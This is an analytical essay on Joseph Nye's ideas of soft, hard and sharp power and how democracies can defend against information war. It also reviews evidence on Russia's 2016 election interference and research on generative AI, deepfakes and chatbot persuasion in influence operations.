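# Joseph Nye on soft power, sharp power, information war and AI

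## Soft power, hard power and sharp power

Joseph Nye (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who coined the term "soft power". Soft power is the ability to get what one wants from others by attraction and persuasion, while hard power uses coercion or payment. Nye taught at Harvard University, where he was dean of the Kennedy School of Government. In Washington he served as an assistant secretary of defense, a deputy under secretary of state and chair of the National Intelligence Council. From 2018 he also wrote about "sharp power", a term two other writers had coined for the ways authoritarian states influence democracies. Nye counted sharp power as a form of hard power because it works by deceiving people. This classification depends on distinguishing persuasion from coercion, which is harder in practice than in his examples.

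Nye arrived at "soft power" while arguing that the United States was not in decline, a minority view in the late 1980s. Paul Kennedy had argued in his bestseller *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that the country suffered from "imperial overstretch", and many people expected Japan to overtake it economically. *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (Nye, 2023) reprints Nye's 1990 reply. He acknowledged that the American share of world product had fallen from more than a third after the Second World War to a little over a fifth in the 1980s, but argued that the starting point was artificial because the war had strengthened the United States and weakened the other great powers. He added that the share had held steady since the mid-1970s, averaging 23 percent.

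Nye felt that military and economic strength did not fully account for American power, since other countries often went along with the United States because they liked what it stood for. Scholars of international relations tended to treat power as something "you could drop on your foot or drop on a city", and they had no good word for this kind. Nye called it "soft power" in his book *Bound to Lead* (1990). The historian Martin Kramer (2026) points out that the concept began as an argument about American strength, not as a response to the Middle East after 2001. In *Soft power*, Nye (2021) calls it absurd to think he had discovered a new kind of behaviour, and mentions that one of his own works starts with a quotation from Lao Tzu.

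### Three ways to get a wallet

Nye defines power as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes you want. In *Countering the Authoritarian Challenge* (2020), he names three ways to do this: threats of coercion, payments, and the attraction or persuasion that makes others want what you want. The first two are hard power and the third is soft power.

Nye liked to explain the difference between hard and soft power with the example of a wallet, as he does in *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power* (January 2018). A robber who puts a gun to your head and demands your wallet is using hard power, and it makes no difference what you want or think. Someone who tries to talk you into giving the wallet up freely is using soft power, which depends entirely on what you want and think.

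People often use "soft power" to mean anything short of military force, which Nye regarded as a mistake. Payment is hard power, even though nobody gets hurt. In a column in Asia Times (2018), he added that a spoken threat is also hard power, even though it consists only of words. So using information isn't soft power just because information is intangible.

According to Nye, a country's soft power comes mainly from its culture, its political values and its foreign policies. The culture has to appeal to the people it reaches, the country has to live up to its values at home and abroad, and others have to see its policies as legitimate. Civil society produces much of this appeal, which makes it hard for a government to use, because a democratic government cannot command film studios the way it commands its navy.

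Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* (2025), a critique on an international relations blog, argues that the hard/soft vocabulary conflates the type of resource with the way a state uses it. Armed forces can attract, for instance when they reassure allies or add to a country's prestige, and cultural resources can coerce. Nye's formal definition classifies power by how it works, but in everyday use his readers, and sometimes Nye himself, classify it by resource, so they treat a television channel as soft power and a tank as hard power regardless of how a state uses them.

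Soft power is not good in itself. The hijackers of September 2001 acted for Osama bin Laden without threats or payment, because his ideas attracted them. Nye concludes that it is "not necessarily better to twist minds than to twist arms". He still thinks that, in terms of human autonomy, soft power is preferable to using a gun even when the ends are evil, because it depends on what he calls voluntarism, meaning that the person influenced still chooses.

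### Walker and Ludwig's term, and Nye's version of it

Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig introduced the term "sharp power" in *Sharp Power*, a December 2017 report from the National Endowment for Democracy. The Endowment is an American foundation, funded by Congress, that supports democratic groups abroad. For the report, three research institutes in Argentina, Poland and Slovakia listed what the Chinese and Russian governments were doing in the media, universities, cultural life and think tanks of those countries and Peru. Much of what they listed looked like ordinary cultural diplomacy, such as newspaper supplements, language classes, New Year festivals and trips for journalists.

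Walker and Ludwig thought that the soft power label had misled people about what Beijing and Moscow were doing. If the two governments mainly wanted to suppress criticism and make democracy look no better than the alternative, they could succeed without being liked. But people who assumed that they were trying to be liked would conclude from their poor image in the democracies that they were wasting their money and that nobody needed to worry. One of Walker and Ludwig's examples comes from Slovakia, where President Andrej Kiska met the Dalai Lama in 2016. Shortly afterwards, the Chinese embassy and the Confucius Institute at the Slovak University of Technology, a Chinese-funded language and culture centre, co-sponsored an exhibition titled "A Chinese Story: Chinese Tibet".

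Their term covers a good deal. Walker (2018), in *What Is "Sharp Power"?*, describes an approach that typically involves censorship, or manipulation that weakens independent institutions, and he calls it "neither really soft nor hard". Several of his main cases are about silencing people. In 2014 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, in return for access to Chinese audiences, agreed to drop news that Beijing disliked from its Mandarin service. In August 2017 Cambridge University Press took about 300 articles off a Chinese website after a Chinese regulator threatened to block all of its journals. (Both later reversed course.)

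Nye accepted the term a month after the report appeared but narrowed its meaning. He defined sharp power as "the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes" and classed it as a type of hard power. His model example is from the 1980s, when the KGB, the Soviet security service, used an anonymous letter to a small New Delhi newspaper to plant the rumour that American biological weapons research had produced AIDS.

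The two definitions differ on who can use sharp power. Walker and Ludwig allow that China and Russia do some normal public diplomacy, meaning a government's open efforts to win over foreign publics, but they add that the nature of the two political systems "invariably and fundamentally" colours it. *What Sharp Power?*, an essay on the blog of the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, objects that this defines sharp power by who does it, whereas Nye defines it by how and why. The objection seems fair when applied to Walker and Ludwig's general statements, though their individual cases mostly do describe methods. Nye's definition can apply to an American operation as easily as a Chinese one, and he did apply it to American operations.

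### Is deception a kind of coercion?

Nye never set his argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Attraction and persuasion work through the subject's own choice.
2. Deception, if there is enough of it, takes that choice away.
3. Influence that takes choice away is coercion.
4. Coercion is hard power, so deceptive influence is hard power.

Influence is soft only while the person influenced can still choose freely, which requires openness and limits on deliberate deception.

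The wallet example supports the first step less well than it seems to. A swindler could get the wallet by posing as a collector for a children's hospital. The outcome would still depend on what the owner wants and thinks, just as it does in honest persuasion. If soft power were whatever works through the target's beliefs and desires, the swindle would count as soft power. Nye therefore needs a stricter condition than the example provides, namely that the owner's choice is free.

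Nye gives two different thresholds for when framing becomes coercive. He concedes that all persuasion involves decisions about how to frame information, and he says that framing crosses into coercion when it "shades into deception". In his Asia Times column of the same month, he sets a higher threshold, writing that framing always limits voluntarism somewhat but that "extreme deception" can be viewed as coercive. A great deal of political communication falls between the two, such as an accurate statistic that omits an inconvenient year. One possible test is whether people would have chosen differently had they known what the speaker was hiding. This works tolerably for a swindled individual, but nobody can apply it with much confidence to an electorate of millions, most of whom had several reasons for their vote.

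Because the test covers only "deliberate" deception, it depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, which outsiders usually have to guess. Bin Laden told his recruits that Islam was under threat, and Nye counts his hold over them as soft power. That classification is correct if bin Laden believed his own story, even though the story was wrong. If he knowingly lied, he was using hard power, even though the recruits did the same thing.

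The third step looks like the weakest. In ordinary speech, a deceived person is cheated and a threatened person is coerced. Lawyers also distinguish fraud from duress, though either can undo a contract. A robber's victim understands the options but finds all but one unbearable, while a swindler's victim has good options but is wrong about what they are. Nye answers in the Asia Times column that extreme deception, "though not violent", prevents meaningful choice. He thus defines coercion by its effect on the victim and leaves out the threat.

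Nye was entitled to define it this way, but the definition fits awkwardly with the rest of his scheme. He also counts payment as hard power, and someone who accepts a fair price can still choose, so hard power does not always remove choice. The argument does establish that deceptive influence is not soft power, if one grants the first two steps. Whether it belongs with tanks and sanctions, as Nye thought, or in a category of its own, as Walker thought, is much more a matter of convenience.

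Nye was not consistent about what makes sharp power sharp. In Oxford Political Review's *Interview with Joseph Nye* (2019), he again called it a subset of hard power, but said it rests on using information "for disruption and destruction". The Pacific Council's *Democracies Should Fight Sharp Power with Soft Power* reports that, at a discussion Ludwig moderated, he contrasted the ability to attract with the ability to manipulate. A state can disrupt or manipulate with true information, as Russian intelligence did with the emails it stole from American Democrats in 2016. The deception was about who was releasing the emails, though their content was largely real.

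### The test on Nye's own cases

The difference between hiding the source and falsifying the content explains most of the trouble with Nye's examples. Nye says the Russian channel RT and the Chinese news agency Xinhua are using soft power when they broadcast openly abroad, and that democracies should accept this even if they dislike the message. The audience knows who is talking and can discount what it hears accordingly.

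But an openly broadcast lie meets Nye's condition of openness and fails his other condition, the limit on deliberate deception. He did not say which takes priority. In the same article he lists RT among the instruments Russian intelligence used to disrupt American news coverage in 2016, which puts the channel on both sides of his distinction between soft and sharp power. The least bad solution is probably to apply the test to each broadcast rather than to the broadcaster. An honest RT report is then soft power and a fabricated one is sharp power, though less sharp than the same fabrication from a fake local newspaper, because RT's logo gives viewers a reason to doubt it.

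However, a story that Russian state media released openly can reach its eventual audience without its source. The Polish researcher Jacek Kucharczyk, whose findings Walker and Ludwig summarise in the National Endowment for Democracy report, concluded that few people in Central Europe watch or read Russian state media directly. Polish websites pick up the stories, and readers who would distrust a Russian outlet find them easier to accept from a local one.

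China Radio International is the opposite case. The Asia Times column says that it covertly backed 33 radio stations in 14 countries, which for Nye crossed into sharp power. He does not claim that the stations broadcast falsehoods. The hidden ownership would have been enough even if their programmes had been identical to Xinhua's. This makes the test easy to apply, since investigators can find out who owns a station far more readily than they can judge how freely its listeners chose. But the test sometimes measures disclosure rather than freedom, because a listener who would have kept tuning in after learning who paid for the programme has lost little freedom.

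Nye also gives an American example of sharp power. During the Cold War the CIA secretly supported the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anti-communist intellectuals that published magazines and held conferences. Many of the contributors presumably believed what they wrote, so again the only deception was about who was supporting them. The case fits the voluntariness test well but fits Nye's official definition rather badly, because the definition requires "hostile purposes". The CIA was hostile to the Soviet Union, but the people it deceived were mostly writers and readers in friendly countries. If deception takes away choice, it does so whether or not the deceiver wishes the victim well, so the clause about hostility adds nothing to the argument.

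There were about 500 Confucius Institutes when Nye wrote. He did not think government money made them sharp power, since the BBC also has government backing and remains credible. In his view, an institute becomes sharp power "only when" it tries to infringe on academic freedom. Walker reports that institute staff have at times tried to stop host universities from holding discussions on Taiwan or Tibet. Such pressure is serious, but it need not deceive anyone. Walker also notes that the contracts between universities and the institutes are generally confidential. Nye could have based his verdict on this secrecy, since it fails the openness condition, but he did not.

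The same thing happens with visas and markets. When China threatened to restrict an Australian publisher's access to its market over a critical book, the Asia Times column classes this as economic hard power, which fits Nye's definition. A few paragraphs later, Nye writes that exchange programmes can "shade into sharp power" when a government manipulates visas to discourage criticism. But a scholar who expects to lose a visa for writing the wrong article has been threatened and usually knows it. By Nye's definition this is coercion without deception, so calling it sharp power uses Walker's broader meaning of the term.

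Nye's narrow definition of sharp power, which is based on deception, covers more of Walker's material than it first appears to, because censorship misleads readers as well as coercing publishers. Cambridge University Press knew what the Chinese regulator wanted, but a student in China who searched its website after the 300 articles had gone might well have taken the remainder for the full archive. Walker cites the historian Glenn Tiffert, who found that censors had removed dozens of articles, some from the 1950s, from the online editions of journals published in China. Self-censorship misleads readers in a similar way, since they seldom learn about the article that a nervous author decided not to write. However, Nye's definition covers only the effect on the audience and leaves the threat itself under ordinary hard power.

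### Whether attraction is voluntary in the first place

All of this assumes that attraction is voluntary as long as no one is deceived. Janice Bially Mattern, an international relations scholar, challenged that assumption in *Why Soft Power Isn't So Soft* (2005). She argued that writers on soft power treat attraction as either natural or the product of persuasive argument, and that neither account makes sense in world politics. She proposed that states often build attraction through "representational force", a nonphysical form of coercion that works through language. A speaker describes a situation so that listeners cannot disagree without becoming someone they cannot bear to be. President George W. Bush's statement in September 2001 that every nation was either with the United States or with the terrorists fits this description, because it left no position for a government that wanted to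 be neither. Bially Mattern concluded that soft power is a continuation of hard power by other means.

The political theorist Steven Lukes approached the problem from the perspective of the person influenced. He distinguishes three dimensions of power, which he describes as winning open decisions, keeping issues off the agenda, and shaping what people want. Someone subject to the third kind may feel no pressure, because the wants it has produced feel like their own. Lukes found soft power too blunt a concept. "Getting others to want what you want" describes a good teacher and a skilled indoctrinator equally well. In *Power, Soft or Deep?*, the philosopher Peter Baumann and the historian Gisela Cramer similarly judge Nye's account too unclear to be of much analytical use, but they grant that he was trying to describe something important and neglected, the power to influence people's will and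 not just their behaviour.

*Whither Soft Power?* (Bakalov 2019) surveyed what was by then a large literature and found little agreement in it. Nye started his 2021 article from that survey, responded to several criticisms, and then used sharp power to illustrate the relation between coercion and voluntarism. He grants near the beginning that power is a contested concept and that humans live in "a web of inherited social forces". Three years earlier, in the Asia Times column, he had already written that structural features of the social environment limit voluntarism, as framing does. In the Oxford Political Review interview, he associated himself with Lukes's approach. He preferred it to that of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who saw power as present everywhere, because Nye could find no distinctions at that level of abstraction that would help anyone choose a policy.

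Together, these remarks suggest that freedom of choice is a matter of degree. Nye could say that no choice is perfectly free, but a listener who knows that the Chinese government owns a station is freer than one who does not, and a government can use that difference to decide what to tolerate without a complete theory of the will. This is a reasonable reply to Lukes, who also wants to distinguish better from worse influence. It is a weaker reply to Bially Mattern. Bush spoke in public, under his own name, and may well have believed what he said, so he arguably met the voluntariness test's two requirements, openness and honesty. Governments that heard him still had reason to feel that he had left them little choice.

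## Information war against democracies: the 2019 essay

In February 2019 Nye examined how a democracy should defend itself against information war, in which a state uses information to weaken, divide or manipulate an opponent. His essay *Protecting Democracy in an Era of Cyber Information War* (Nye, 2019), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, begins with a failed prediction. In the 1990s many people in Washington expected the internet to weaken autocracies by ending their monopoly on information. President Bill Clinton compared Chinese efforts to control the internet to trying to "nail jello to the wall". The Bush and Obama administrations paid for technology that helped dissidents communicate.

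By 2019 China largely controlled what its citizens saw and said online, and Russia had used American social media to interfere in the 2016 presidential election. Nye concluded that the advantage had shifted to autocracies, because they can filter incoming information while open democracies let in their opponents along with everyone else. He did not want democracies to respond by closing themselves off, since they were defending openness and trust. He wrote that any policy should start with the doctor's rule, "first, do no harm".

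### An old technique at a lower price

Nye thought information war was an old practice that had become faster and cheaper. Britain used information to draw the United States towards war with Germany in 1917 and again in 1941, and both superpowers interfered in foreign elections during the Cold War. Such operations used to need trained agents, foreign bank accounts and cash, and a government might have to ransom a spy who failed. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, costs almost nothing, and the sender can try again if nobody clicks on it.

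Nye's main comparison is between two rumours. The KGB planted its AIDS rumour in New Delhi in 1983, and it took four years to reach its full effect. "Pizzagate", the 2016 rumour that Hillary Clinton's campaign manager ran a child sex ring in a Washington restaurant, spread almost instantly. The comparison is imperfect because KGB officers invented the AIDS story, whereas American internet users put together most of Pizzagate themselves from emails that Russian hackers had stolen. Pizzagate is therefore good evidence of how fast a rumour can spread, but much weaker evidence of what a foreign government can achieve by planting one.

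Nye's summary also leaves out two changes he describes elsewhere in the essay. Social media companies sell their users' attention to advertisers, so their algorithms promote whatever keeps people looking, and outrage does that well. The companies also let advertisers choose an audience by its interests, whereas the KGB could not choose which readers of a New Delhi newspaper saw the letter.

### How many people Russia reached, and how many it moved

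Most of Russia's social media campaign in 2016 came from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government. Nye reports that 126 million Americans saw posts from 470 of the agency's Facebook accounts, and that it reached another 20 million people on Instagram. About 10 million people saw advertisements Russian accounts had bought. Russian operatives also publicised 129 staged events on Facebook, which drew the attention of 340,000 users. Nye quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who called the campaign "the most successful covert influence campaign in recorded history".

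Nye thought it "far too simple" to blame social media for the election result, since the result was narrow and American voters are subject to many influences. But he held that Russia had achieved a deeper goal of causing disruption and discrediting the democratic model.

The numbers measure how many people could have seen the content more than how many paid attention to it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, point out that Facebook's 126 million were people who could have seen the content at some time over two years. To find out whether such exposure changed anyone's mind, they used a YouGov survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers then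 collected the 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

Exposure was very uneven. One percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of it, and ten percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who were going to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

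Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. That rules out a large effect but not quite one that could have mattered, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.78 points each.

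The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They could see which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones people read, they could not assign exposure at random, and they covered only Twitter. They also did not examine the theft and release of Democratic emails, which may have mattered more than the posts.

Economists have tried to get around the lack of a randomized experiment. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the trolls' output fell by 35 percent on Russian public holidays and that the Democrats' odds in election betting markets rose on those days. The method is ingenious, but the markets had been open for only two years, which included about fourteen such holidays, and the odds reflect what gamblers expected, not how people voted.

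The best evidence of an effect concerns turnout. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, had about 13,500 people install a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers looked for advertisements that discouraged voting. In one, the Internet Research Agency used the name of a Black American group to tell users interested in Martin Luther King "Don't go to vote". The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. Turnout was 65.9 percent among people who had seen such advertisements and 67.8 percent among those who had not, after the two groups were weighted to match on 35 characteristics. The gap was much wider, about 17 points, among nonwhite voters in the mostly nonwhite counties of closely contested states, though that estimate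 is imprecise.

Russia was not responsible for all of this, because Kim and colleagues counted every sponsor that had not reported its spending to the authorities, and some were American. The result is also fragile, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political advertisements, or only with people who had seen none. They seem to have reached their figure of 4.7 million lost votes by applying the 1.86-point gap to every adult in the country, as if all of them had seen such an advertisement.

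Kim and colleagues can be right about turnout even if Eady and colleagues are right about opinions. Persuading a lukewarm supporter to stay at home is probably easier than changing a committed voter's mind, and an average over the whole population can hide an effect on a small group. So Nye's caution about the result has held up well. His claim about the deeper goal is harder to test. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. If so, statements like Hayden's helped Russia by spreading that belief.

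### Different attacks need different remedies

Nye separates several kinds of attack because a remedy for one may be useless or harmful against another. Tampering with voting machines or voter rolls is the most direct kind, and he thought it might be the easiest to deal with. Russians scanned election systems in at least 22 states in 2016. But American elections are decentralised, and by 2019 about 80 percent of voters used machines with paper ballots or a paper backup, so an attacker would have to alter many separate records without leaving a trace. The remedy is mostly technical: paper, audits and trained local officials. The theft of campaign emails also has a technical remedy, which is encryption and a second login step.

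Fake news, by which Nye means deliberate disinformation in the form of a news report, is much harder to counter. Fact-checkers are slow, and by repeating a false story they may lead more people to believe it. Software could not reliably identify it either. In 2018 Facebook's systems caught 96 percent of adult nudity but only 38 percent of hate speech, which depends more on context. Removal also raises free speech problems, because Americans have a right to pass on a Russian story. Nye adds that a foreign state may do more damage by promoting accurate news about polarising Americans than by spreading anything false. He favours warning the public in advance, which seemed to have helped in European elections, and making the companies explain how they decide what to remove.

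With false accounts and groups the free speech problem mostly disappears. In May 2016 two crowds screamed at each other outside a mosque in Houston, and Russian trolls had planned and promoted both protests. A Russian account called Blacktivist had 360,000 likes on Facebook, more than the verified Black Lives Matter page. A company that removes such an account does not have to judge whether its posts are true or acceptable, only whether the account holder is who he claims to be. This is the openness half of Nye's test for soft power. (He treats AI-made videos as a further kind of attack.)

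### Resilience, deterrence and diplomacy

Nye's strategy has three parts. The first, resilience, covers the remedies above, along with better security in government and stricter liability for makers of insecure software. He relayed several proposals by Laura Rosenberger, a specialist in foreign interference, including a law applying television's disclosure rules to online political advertisements and a requirement that platforms label automated accounts. He opposed breaking up the companies, preferring regular consultation with government and independent scrutiny of their algorithms.

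On deterrence, he thought that the Cold War had misled people. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, whereas governments deter crime imperfectly and still find it worth doing. He lists four mechanisms:

- **Punishment** threatens the attacker with costs afterwards. These need not be digital, and Nye suggests sanctions on a leader's inner circle, or publishing details of a leader's hidden assets.
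- **Denial** makes an attack harder and less likely to succeed, so that it is not worth trying.
- **Entanglement** means that the attacker would suffer from the damage too. Nye thought the United States and Russia were too little connected for this to work. He later judged it more useful against China.
- **Norms** make an attack costly to the attacker's reputation. Nye considered them weak in cyberspace compared with the taboo on biological weapons.

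An invented example shows why he wanted to combine them. Suppose a successful influence operation would be worth 100 points to a government. Running it takes 10 points' worth of resources, and it has a 40 percent chance of success. Better defences cut that chance to 20 percent and raise the resources needed to 15 points. A credible threat of punishment adds a 25 percent chance of a 40-point penalty.

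| Defender's policy | Expected gain | Cost | Expected penalty | Net value to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 10 | 0 | +30 |
| Denial only | 20 | 15 | 0 | +5 |
| Punishment only | 40 | 10 | 10 | +20 |
| Both | 20 | 15 | 10 | −5 |

With these numbers, the operation stops being worthwhile for the attacker only if both policies are in place. The example also shows a difficulty that Nye did not discuss. If the scandal that follows exposure is worth 24 points to the attacker, the 25 percent chance of being caught adds 6 points to the expected gain, which makes the operation worthwhile again.

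The last part of the strategy is diplomacy. Nye thought a treaty banning cyber weapons was hopeless, because the same program can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it, and a state could quickly rebuild any stockpile it gave up. He instead proposed rules of behaviour modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited naval manoeuvres that might lead to escalation without giving up any ships. The two countries would agree not to interfere covertly in each other's politics but would still allow open broadcasting and criticism, following the line between sharp and soft power. If they could not agree on a definition, each could announce its own limits and consult the other when something went wrong.

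The naval model fits only partly. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and each could see what the other's ships were doing, whereas election interference is deliberate and meant to be secret. Another problem is that, by Nye's own account, the Kremlin saw the uprisings in neighbouring countries as the result of an American information war conducted through soft power. To Moscow, then, a rule that bans covert accounts but protects broadcasters and pro-democracy groups would ban Russia's best weapon while allowing America's.

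### The sceptics and Nye's replies

Sceptics about deterrence point out that President Barack Obama personally warned President Vladimir Putin in September 2016 to stop interfering in the American election, and Putin did not. Nye answers that this was a poor test because domestic politics had held back the American response, which he called "pusillanimous". He adds that nobody had attacked the American power grid, although Russia and China had reportedly penetrated it, and infers that deterrence works at that level. The first reply is fair, but the second is weaker, since a state may leave a grid alone because it has no reason yet to attack it.

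Others doubted that any agreement with Russia was possible. Some said that the two countries' values were too different, but Nye replied that the gap had been wider in the Cold War and had not prevented agreements. Some argued that Russia had nothing to gain because its own elections are meaningless, and he answered that it would still want to avoid other kinds of retaliation. A third group disliked the moral equivalence that an agreement would imply between the two countries. Nye thought that the United States, as the more open country, had more to lose and should follow its interest. He quoted the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who wanted Washington to admit its past interference in elections and renounce it. Nye did not expect quick results, and in *How US and Russia can lay down the rules of the cyber-road*, a column from before the 2020 election, he conceded that the climate for an agreement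 was "not promising".

The sceptics' best evidence was Russia's conduct in December 2015. That month the United Nations General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace, which Russia had helped to write, including one against attacking civilian infrastructure. In the same month Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid and left about 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. Nye discussed this case in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (Nye, 2022), a *Foreign Affairs* article. He argued that a broken norm is still useful because it gives other states grounds to hold the offender to account and helps them recruit allies. Norms also take time to develop. Two decades passed between Hiroshima and the first treaties limiting nuclear weapons.

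Nye argued that states come to accept limits because they need to coordinate, fear unintended consequences, care about their reputations, and face pressure at home. He used privateering as an example of unintended consequences. Governments in the eighteenth century hired private ships to raid their enemies, but gave up the practice in the nineteenth because the raiders had become too costly to control. He thought that states that now rely on criminal hackers might learn the same lesson.

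By this time he was asking for less. *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs 'Drunken Party' Approach* (Nye, 2021) likens the problem to a loud party next door, an image he used again in Foreign Affairs. The neighbours cannot stop the music, but they can say at what volume they will call the police. This is more realistic than a ban, and it fits his comparison with crime. But his appeal to patience is hard to disprove, because anyone who believes that norms develop slowly can explain any violation as an early stage of that development.

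### What became of the proposals

The United States has since dismantled much of the defence that Nye wanted to strengthen. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Two months later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center in countering foreign disinformation.

The cuts also reached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections. The second Trump administration has cut thousands of workers whose job was to keep elections secure, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. In every federal election from 2018 to 2024, CISA ran a war room where federal, state and local officials shared intelligence. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of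 Midterms* (2026), reported that the agency would be largely absent from the November 2026 vote. CISA offered some renewed help that autumn, and Arizona planned to accept it. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, reported that the help came too late for some election officials and that smaller jurisdictions had fewer resources to fall back on. The president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

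Paper ballots do not depend on CISA, so the defence against altered vote counts has probably suffered least. The larger loss is probably in detecting covert campaigns and warning the public about them. Punishment also depends on this work, because a government cannot penalise an attacker it has not identified, and it requires officials who accept that an attack took place. A 2025 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accused senior officials, including the director of the CIA, of rewriting the history of 2016 as if the later investigations that documented Russia's interference had never happened.

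Nye's ideas about platforms made more progress in Europe than in America. The Honest Ads Act, a bill to extend television's disclosure rules to online political advertising, had not become law when Nye died in May 2025. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain their removals, hear appeals and give approved researchers access to data, which is close to what he had recommended.

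International norms have developed slowly, as Nye predicted. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which included Nye, proposed a norm against interfering with electoral systems. In July 2025, UN member states agreed to set up a permanent forum on how states behave in cyberspace. The United States and Russia had made no agreement on elections by the time Nye died, and Russian interference had continued. A few months before the 2024 election, the US Justice Department seized websites that it said were part of a Russian operation.

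## Generative AI and influence operations

Nye wrote perhaps two pages in total about what AI adds to deception, mostly in passing. In them he made or implied four testable claims: AI makes deception cheaper, it makes deception more persuasive, a deepfake released late in a campaign can swing an election, and detection lags behind. (A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen.) The first claim has held up well. Experiments support the second, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with lying. Nobody has demonstrated the third, and the fourth looks right so far.

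### What Nye said, 2018 to 2024

Nye's earliest remark on this, in *Is fake news here to stay?* (2018), concerns advertising more than fakery. He wrote that big data and AI allow "micro-targeting", which leaves people in a bubble of others who think alike. He added that AI was no "silver bullet" against fake news.

Two months later, he gave deepfakes two paragraphs in the Hoover Institution essay. Older fakes could often be spotted by odd lighting or slightly unnatural speech rhythms, but machine learning was removing those signs. He worried most about a fake that appears late in a campaign, particularly a brief offensive remark inserted into otherwise genuine video, because it might stay credible long enough to change the result. Companies were working on digital watermarks, but he doubted that detection would advance as fast as deception. He also thought that AI might eventually help defenders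 as much as attackers, if democracies invested in it.

In a 2021 interview, Nye said that AI could help a user see a foreign audience's perspective, but that it needs a human interpreter, especially where emotions and creativity are involved. This is his one remark about AI as an aid to soft power, and it survives as the interviewers' paraphrase in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Recalling Joseph Nye's Reflections on Public Diplomacy, Space Exploration and AI*.

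Nye first linked generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) to soft power in February 2024, at the event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The American Century* (2024). When asked about social media, he replied that voters might see a picture of Joe Biden or Donald Trump "doing something extraordinarily awful" on the eve of an election and be unable to tell whether it was true. He said that if this eroded American democracy, it would also erode American soft power, since many foreigners admire how Americans conduct themselves more than what their government does. He added, "I don't know the answers."

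That July he wrote a column on AI and national security, which the Oman Observer published as *Artificial intelligence and national security* (2024). The risks it lists include autonomous weapons, programming errors, attacks on computer security and engineered viruses, but not disinformation. The column came out of a meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan foreign policy forum that Nye had co-founded, and it opens the group's collection *Intelligent Defense* (2024). Senator Chris Coons wrote the collection's piece on deepfakes, so Nye may have left the subject to him.

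In 2024, Nye mentioned "deep fakes, and generative bots" in *Think the American century is over?*, a memoir extract published by the Atlantic Council, and again that November in *America's Role in the World*. Both times he listed them among other technologies and said in the next sentence that biotechnology poses even larger challenges.

### The price of deception

Nye argued that the internet made influence operations cheap because a government no longer had to send spies abroad. The government still had to pay people to write, and the Internet Research Agency needed a building full of them. Generative AI removes much of that expense. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*,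 the magician who made the audio received $150 for it.

Skilled persuasion has also become cheap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. The small model's effect on people's opinions rose from about 6 to about 9 points on a 100-point scale, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system.

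OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote comments attacking a Taiwanese video game about resisting the Communist Party. The same operation then produced an article reporting a widespread backlash against the game. It also used ChatGPT to draft its own performance review. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR that such operations had generally not drawn more engagement by using AI. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and it sees only the operators who use its products, while a competent intelligence service would presumably run an open model on its own machines.

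### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The small-model test was part of a much larger project. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement before and after. The average version moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

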